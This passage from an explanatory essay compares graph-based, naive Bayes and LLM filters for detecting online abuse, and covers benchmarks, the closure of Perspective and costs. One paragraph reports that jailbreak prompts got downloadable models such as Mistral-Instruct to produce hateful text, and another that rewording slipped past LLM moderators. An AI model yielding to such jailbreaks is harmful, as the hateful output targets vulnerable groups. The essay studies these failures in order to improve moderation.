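The combination produces about a quarter as many false alarms as using words alone and misses less than half as much abuse, which is good evidence that the two filters detect different things. But the F-measure of 93.3% comes from a test in which half of the messages were abusive. On the whole site, the combination would still wrongly flag about 233,000 messages while catching 720 abusive ones.

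Word counting was still useful. Cécillon and colleagues looked for the smallest set of measurements that would do nearly as well as all 488 combined in a single program, and were left with four. Three described the author's position in the conversation, and the fourth was the decision of a naive Bayes filter. Together the four had an F-measure of 88.1%.

A writer can't get past the graph filter by misspelling an insult or adding "thanks", and he can't control how other players react. But the filter relies partly on those reactions, which don't exist yet when he sends the message. When it used only earlier messages, its F-measure on the first test fell from 83.9% to 79.0%. Neither study reports how well a filter works when it combines words with only earlier messages, so the 93.3% applies to a filter that helps moderators review messages afterwards, not one that blocks them on arrival.

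It is also unclear how much of the result comes from recognising abuse. The graph typically contained about 40 players after an abusive message, but fewer than five after many of the acceptable ones, because those came from small, short-lived channels. The filter may have learned partly that players report abuse in busy channels. Papegnies and colleagues also found that the author of an abusive message had usually been causing trouble for a while, and that the surrounding messages often included other confirmed abuse, so the filter may be detecting ongoing quarrels more than individual abusive messages.

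An innocent player who answers her abuser is also at the centre of the conversation, with many of the same links. The test drew its acceptable messages at random from a database of four million, so few of them would have been replies like hers. A fairer test would compare abusive messages with acceptable ones from the same quarrels.

The advantage of graphs has not carried over to other sites so far. *WAC* (Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues, 2020) tested the combined filter on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using a new collection of about 193,000 labelled messages with their conversations. The F-measure was about 75%, against 85% to 88% for Perspective, which used only the text. The 75% also looks better than it should beside the SpaceOrigin figures, because it averages in the filter's performance on acceptable messages, which are easier to get right. The team attributes the weak result to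 its simple word measurements and the shape of the conversations. Wikipedia discussions have 13 messages on average and branch into separate replies, whereas the filter was designed for long, continuous chat.

Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour (2025), in *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings*, replaced the hand-picked measurements with ones learned automatically by neural networks and other programs. On French messages, text alone reached an F-measure of 81.0%, graphs alone 80.6%, and the two together 87.1%. Graphs did no better than text this time, but combining them again added about six points.

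None of this would help much against a harasser who writes privately to one person, because a graph of their exchange has only two players and looks much the same whether or not they are friends.

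## Whether large language models remove these limits

A large language model (LLM) can process the text of messages, whereas a graph shows only that two people are exchanging them. A moderator writes instructions in ordinary words, such as a site's rules, and the model applies them to a message without labelled examples.

An LLM still can't make fewer errors than the best possible text-only filter unless it receives information beyond the comment itself.

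### GPT-3.5 as a Reddit moderator

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) ran an early large test of moderation by a language model in *Watch Your Language*. For each of 95 Reddit communities, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the community's description and rules, then had it judge 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up.

In the median community, moderators had removed 83% of the comments the model flagged, but it caught only 40% of the removals. It did best on r/movies, where it caught 68% of removals with 95% precision. On r/askscience, where experts answer questions, it caught 11%, since judging an answer there often takes knowledge that isn't in the comment or the rules.

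The team then sampled recent comments from 62 of the communities, with removed comments making up their actual share, about 2% on average. Precision dropped to 6.2% and recall to 29%. Most of the drop in precision comes from this low base rate. The earlier figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 8% of acceptable comments. At that error rate, with 29% recall and a 2% base rate, precision would be about 7%.

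The model's real precision was probably higher, because moderators miss some violations. When the team reread the apparent false positives from the first test on r/worldnews, they agreed with the model's decision in 48% of cases. One was a plain "you idiot" insult that moderators had left up.

In the team's second test, on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, the early LLMs did slightly better than Perspective. GPT-3.5 had an F-measure of 0.75, against 0.64 for Perspective at its best setting. It caught 81% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless ones, while Perspective caught 61% and wrongly flagged about 29%. The LLMs had a 77% to 81% chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, compared with 76% for Perspective. GPT-4, a larger model, did no better than GPT-3.5.

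### Spelling, word order and implied meaning

LLMs have done more to remove the problem of unknown spellings than any of the other limits. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, scrambled the letters of nearly every word in a text until people could hardly read it, and many LLMs still performed notably well. A troll who types "idiiot" gains little against such a model. But repeated rewording usually got past the LLM moderators that Jian and colleagues tested.

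An LLM also processes words in sequence, so word order is no longer a basic obstacle, but suspicious words can still mislead it. GPT-3.5 flagged a comment that mocked another user's obsession with Jewish businessmen, apparently because the mockery repeated the obsession. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that GPT-4 had wrongly called toxic and attributed 34% of the mistakes to profanity, slurs or stereotypes.

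*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on texts that people had already labelled as hateful or not. The model agreed with the human labels on about 87% of the texts, the same share as the best existing specialised detector. When it disagreed, it had usually marked a text as hateful that people had called harmless. Its performance differed widely between groups, with an F-measure of 0.96 on texts about Christians and 0.75 on texts about Asian people.

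Implied meaning is harder for LLMs to detect. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) gives the example of a remark that a woman who won promotion so quickly must know how to communicate with male bosses. Every word is polite, and the insult depends on the reader supplying the stereotype. The paper tested several LLMs on implicit hate speech and found that the best model varied from one collection to another.

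An LLM is trained on so much text that it can often supply the stereotype, which a naive Bayes filter never can, but it doesn't do so reliably. In 2023, GPT-4 missed many comments that insulted nobody directly, along with others that it classed as jokes, sarcasm or opinions. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which GPT-4o often misread hate expressed as a metaphor. The same review cites evidence that LLMs do substantially better when the prompt identifies whom a message is about, so some of their misreadings are due to missing information.

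### What the earlier messages add

Kumar and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 on 4,131 replies it had misjudged, this time including the comment each one answered. This corrected 40% of the wrongful flags but only 6% of the missed removals. They reran only the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct decisions the added text would have reversed.

Results are less encouraging on a harder test, *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which contains 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 Reddit communities. In each pair, both comments come from the same discussion, but a moderator publicly warned only one of them. The model has to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer that no rule was broken. Always choosing "no rules broken" scores 50%.

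GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it was given only the community's rules and the comment. It scored 57.7% when it was also given the discussion, the original post and labels showing which user wrote what. It scored 69% on rules about civility, but under 50% on rules about relevance, evidence and effort.

That scoring is strict. In one example, a commenter tells someone they must work for Dell and calls a businessman a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had cited the rule against accusing people of being paid shills. The test counts this as a failure, though removing the comment would have been right. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Even so, including more of the conversation raised scores by less than three points, and the low scores were on rules whose meaning depends on how each community applies them.

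Moderators' past decisions record some of that practice. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that take instructions in words, like an LLM, but return a choice and a probability instead of text. For each new comment, a search program found the five most similar past cases and added them to the request. One model, Jev, then chose the exact rule more often. The other, Laya, often flagged more or fewer comments without getting better at telling which ones broke the rules.

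Adding a decided case to such a collection corrects errors much faster than retraining a filter. It is also open to the same abuse, because if a site accepted false reports about the Marigold players as precedents, they would skew the model's decisions too. Examples also don't always help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that they added little or nothing to well-written instructions, while one model's average time per post rose from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds.

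The best evidence on private harassment comes from 80,053 Instagram messages that 26 teenagers donated to researchers. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) had people label a sample of the messages in context. The test set contained 7,525 messages that the teenagers had received, of which 40 were harassment. The researchers gave an LLM, Llama 4 Scout, each message with the 50 before it. If it classified the message as harassment, they sent a second request asking it to reconsider more cautiously.

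| System | Harassing messages caught, of 40 | Other messages wrongly flagged, of 7,485 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with 50 earlier messages | 24 | 109 |
| Neural network trained on toxic comments | 13 | 135 |
| Vote of 30 older classifiers, including naive Bayes | 16 | 82 |

The second request was useful because the LLM had wrongly flagged 156 messages after the first. Still, fewer than one in five of its final flags were correct. It also missed some messages that showed sustained hostility without explicit insults, such as one about having loathed someone for years.

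The LLM's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues rewrote the instructions dozens of times, guided by results on these same messages. The LLM also caught only eight more messages, 24 compared with 16. And the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the LLM differs from the older programs in other ways.

The labels were unreliable. Two people labelled each message, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 97.2% of messages, but nearly all of those were messages that neither considered harassment. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.112. If both people flagged messages about equally often, this means they agreed on only about one in fifteen of the messages that either of them flagged. No program can agree with labels like these much better than people agree with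 each other.

### Who is speaking, and why

An LLM can consider who is speaking when it judges a slur, if it is given that information. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) asked LLMs to decide whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and one version of the instructions told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group that had reclaimed the word. On a real site, somebody would have to supply that fact, and few people want a platform to keep a record of their ethnicity or sexuality.

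Knowing the author's identity wouldn't settle every case. The same instructions warn that members of a group can say derogatory things to each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that people judging reclaimed slurs didn't follow one rule, and that the author's identity mattered more for some slurs than for others. Perspective gave each tweet one score, although members of the group and outsiders could judge the same tweet differently.

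A site usually knows who has befriended whom, so both Bayesian filters and LLMs can take friendship into account. An LLM can also use facts that nobody thought to turn into tokens. If a woman tells it that a former classmate uses her old school nickname to humiliate her, it can hide his messages that contain the nickname and leave her sister's alone. A word-counting filter would treat both senders alike. But she has to know that the nickname is a problem, which usually means that she has already received it once.

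Intention is different because there may be no record of it to supply. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) describes trolling in terms of the poster's intention, whether the poster conceals it, and how others interpret it and respond. The interpretations and responses leave traces in the conversation, but a concealed intention may not.

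An LLM monitoring the horse riders' newsgroup could detect that a new member's emergency resembled twenty earlier hoaxes but, like the regulars, couldn't rule out that the member was a real beginner. More information about the account would help only if the site had recorded something that differed between trolls and beginners.

### Abuse that no earlier message resembles

Much of the case for treating abuse like spam depends on repetition, but an LLM can write a different version of an insult for every target, so the messages in a campaign no longer need to share any wording.

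To measure how readily LLMs write hateful text, Becker and colleagues asked nine models for hateful and for positive or neutral texts about 34 groups. Some requests were wrapped in a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Mistral-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced none. GPT-4 had produced 312 in the original HateBench study, which Becker and colleagues were repeating, so its safeguards had improved, but that does little to stop somebody who can choose another model.

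The original study found that detectors often miss subtle or reworded hate, and that deliberate attacks can greatly reduce their accuracy. Becker and colleagues confirmed the general result but thought biased data had slightly exaggerated the problem. OpenAI's newer moderation service withstood the attacks slightly better than its predecessor. These are benchmark results, so they don't show how many real harassers use LLMs.

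An LLM can vary the wording of a campaign's messages, but it doesn't hide how many come from strangers. A limit on such messages would work just as well against a pile-on in which every message was original. A lone harasser is harder to detect this way, but he could already vary his wording without an LLM.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers users no help in moving to another service.

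The forum software Discourse has a plugin that sends posts to Perspective and flags the toxic ones for moderators. Users who ask about a replacement in the plugin's support thread are directed to Discourse's own AI features, which use an LLM to sort posts and can be adapted to each community. When one forum owner complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough, the advice was to switch to a newer version. Reddit's harassment filter also uses an LLM.

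At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times was among its users. Researchers relied on it too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and describe what that dependence cost:

- **Comparable results.** Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed order.
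- **Explanations.** Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure gaps like this but couldn't trace them, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the training comments or how.
- **Independent checks.** Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from the data that trained their language models, and then used it again to grade those models. Its mistakes were therefore part of the standard that was supposed to reveal them.

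After Perspective's closure, nobody can repeat the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare later tools against them.

Perspective flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, so filtering training data with it removed a disproportionate amount of both. LLM moderators trained on the remaining data may be worse at understanding the same messages that word-counting filters get wrong.

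Hartmann and colleagues don't think any available replacement fixes these problems. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it. Programs that apply a written policy let a site choose its own definition of abuse, but few people keep track of changes to the wording. A better tool would also need to know who is speaking to whom, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk for the people the tool is meant to protect.

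### Price, speed and control

A naive Bayes filter only adds up token weights, which takes almost no processing time on an ordinary computer. The processing an LLM needs depends heavily on which model a site chooses. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) timed several LLMs on a message of 1,000 bytes, roughly a long paragraph, and *Beyond the Flag* (2026) measured others on posts about suicide risk.

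| Filter | Cost per million messages | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on the site's own computer | close to nothing | close to nothing |
| Perspective, until it closes | free | 0.1 seconds |
| Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model | $35 | 0.9 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | $690 | 0.6 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model | $1,050 | 0.56 seconds |

The last price was measured on different posts with different instructions, so the table is more useful for comparing orders of magnitude than for ranking. In *Beyond the Flag*, the frontier model Claude Fable 5 cost $7,130 per million and did worse than Haiku at judging severity. *GMP* (2026) similarly concludes that mid-sized models can handle most routine moderation, and that the most capable models may be too slow and expensive for live use.

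Running Haiku on all four million SpaceOrigin messages would cost about $4,200, which a small company could pay. At Perspective's peak volume, Haiku would cost $525,000 a day, compared with about $17,000 for Gemma. Including 50 earlier messages with each request would cost more.

A site could save money by running naive Bayes first and sending only the flagged messages to the LLM. At the error rates in the SpaceOrigin test, the LLM would check about 715,000 messages for $750. But it would never see 184 of the 779 abusive messages, and these would tend to be the ones in ordinary words, which an LLM is best able to recognise. Another option is to use small trained models. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained two on public moderation records to identify the broken rule. Both beat earlier systems and worked in communities that were not in their training data.

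Naive Bayes is the easiest to inspect. If a filter keeps hiding comments about Marigold, a moderator can look up the token, see its weight and set it to zero. An LLM can explain its decision, but that explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the decision.

A naive Bayes filter also changes only when its owner retrains it. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023, its median recall on Kumar and colleagues' Reddit comments fell from 63% to 40% with the same instructions. Small changes to instructions can matter as much. Leaving out the definition of toxicity cut GPT-3.5's recall on toxic comments from 84% to 13%. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue more generally in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that writing rules into a prompt can't fully control what a model does with them. A site can avoid unannounced updates by running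 a downloadable model itself, but it then needs the hardware.

For a personal filter, the main advantage of an LLM is that its user doesn't have to collect thousands of insults before it works. She can describe what she wants hidden and change the description whenever she likes, which suits a quarantine folder she controls. But unless the model runs on her own machine, her private messages, and other people's messages to her, go to the company that runs it. A naive Bayes filter needs far more examples but can keep all of them on an ordinary laptop.

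Some e-mail filters still use naive Bayes. SpamAssassin, a free mail filter first released in 2001, runs many tests on each message, adds up their scores and compares the total with a threshold. One of the tests is a Bayesian filter that the user or administrator trains. Others look up the sender on public blacklists or check whether many people have received the same message. Because these tests also contribute to the total, SpamAssassin can classify a message correctly even when the Bayesian filter is wrong.
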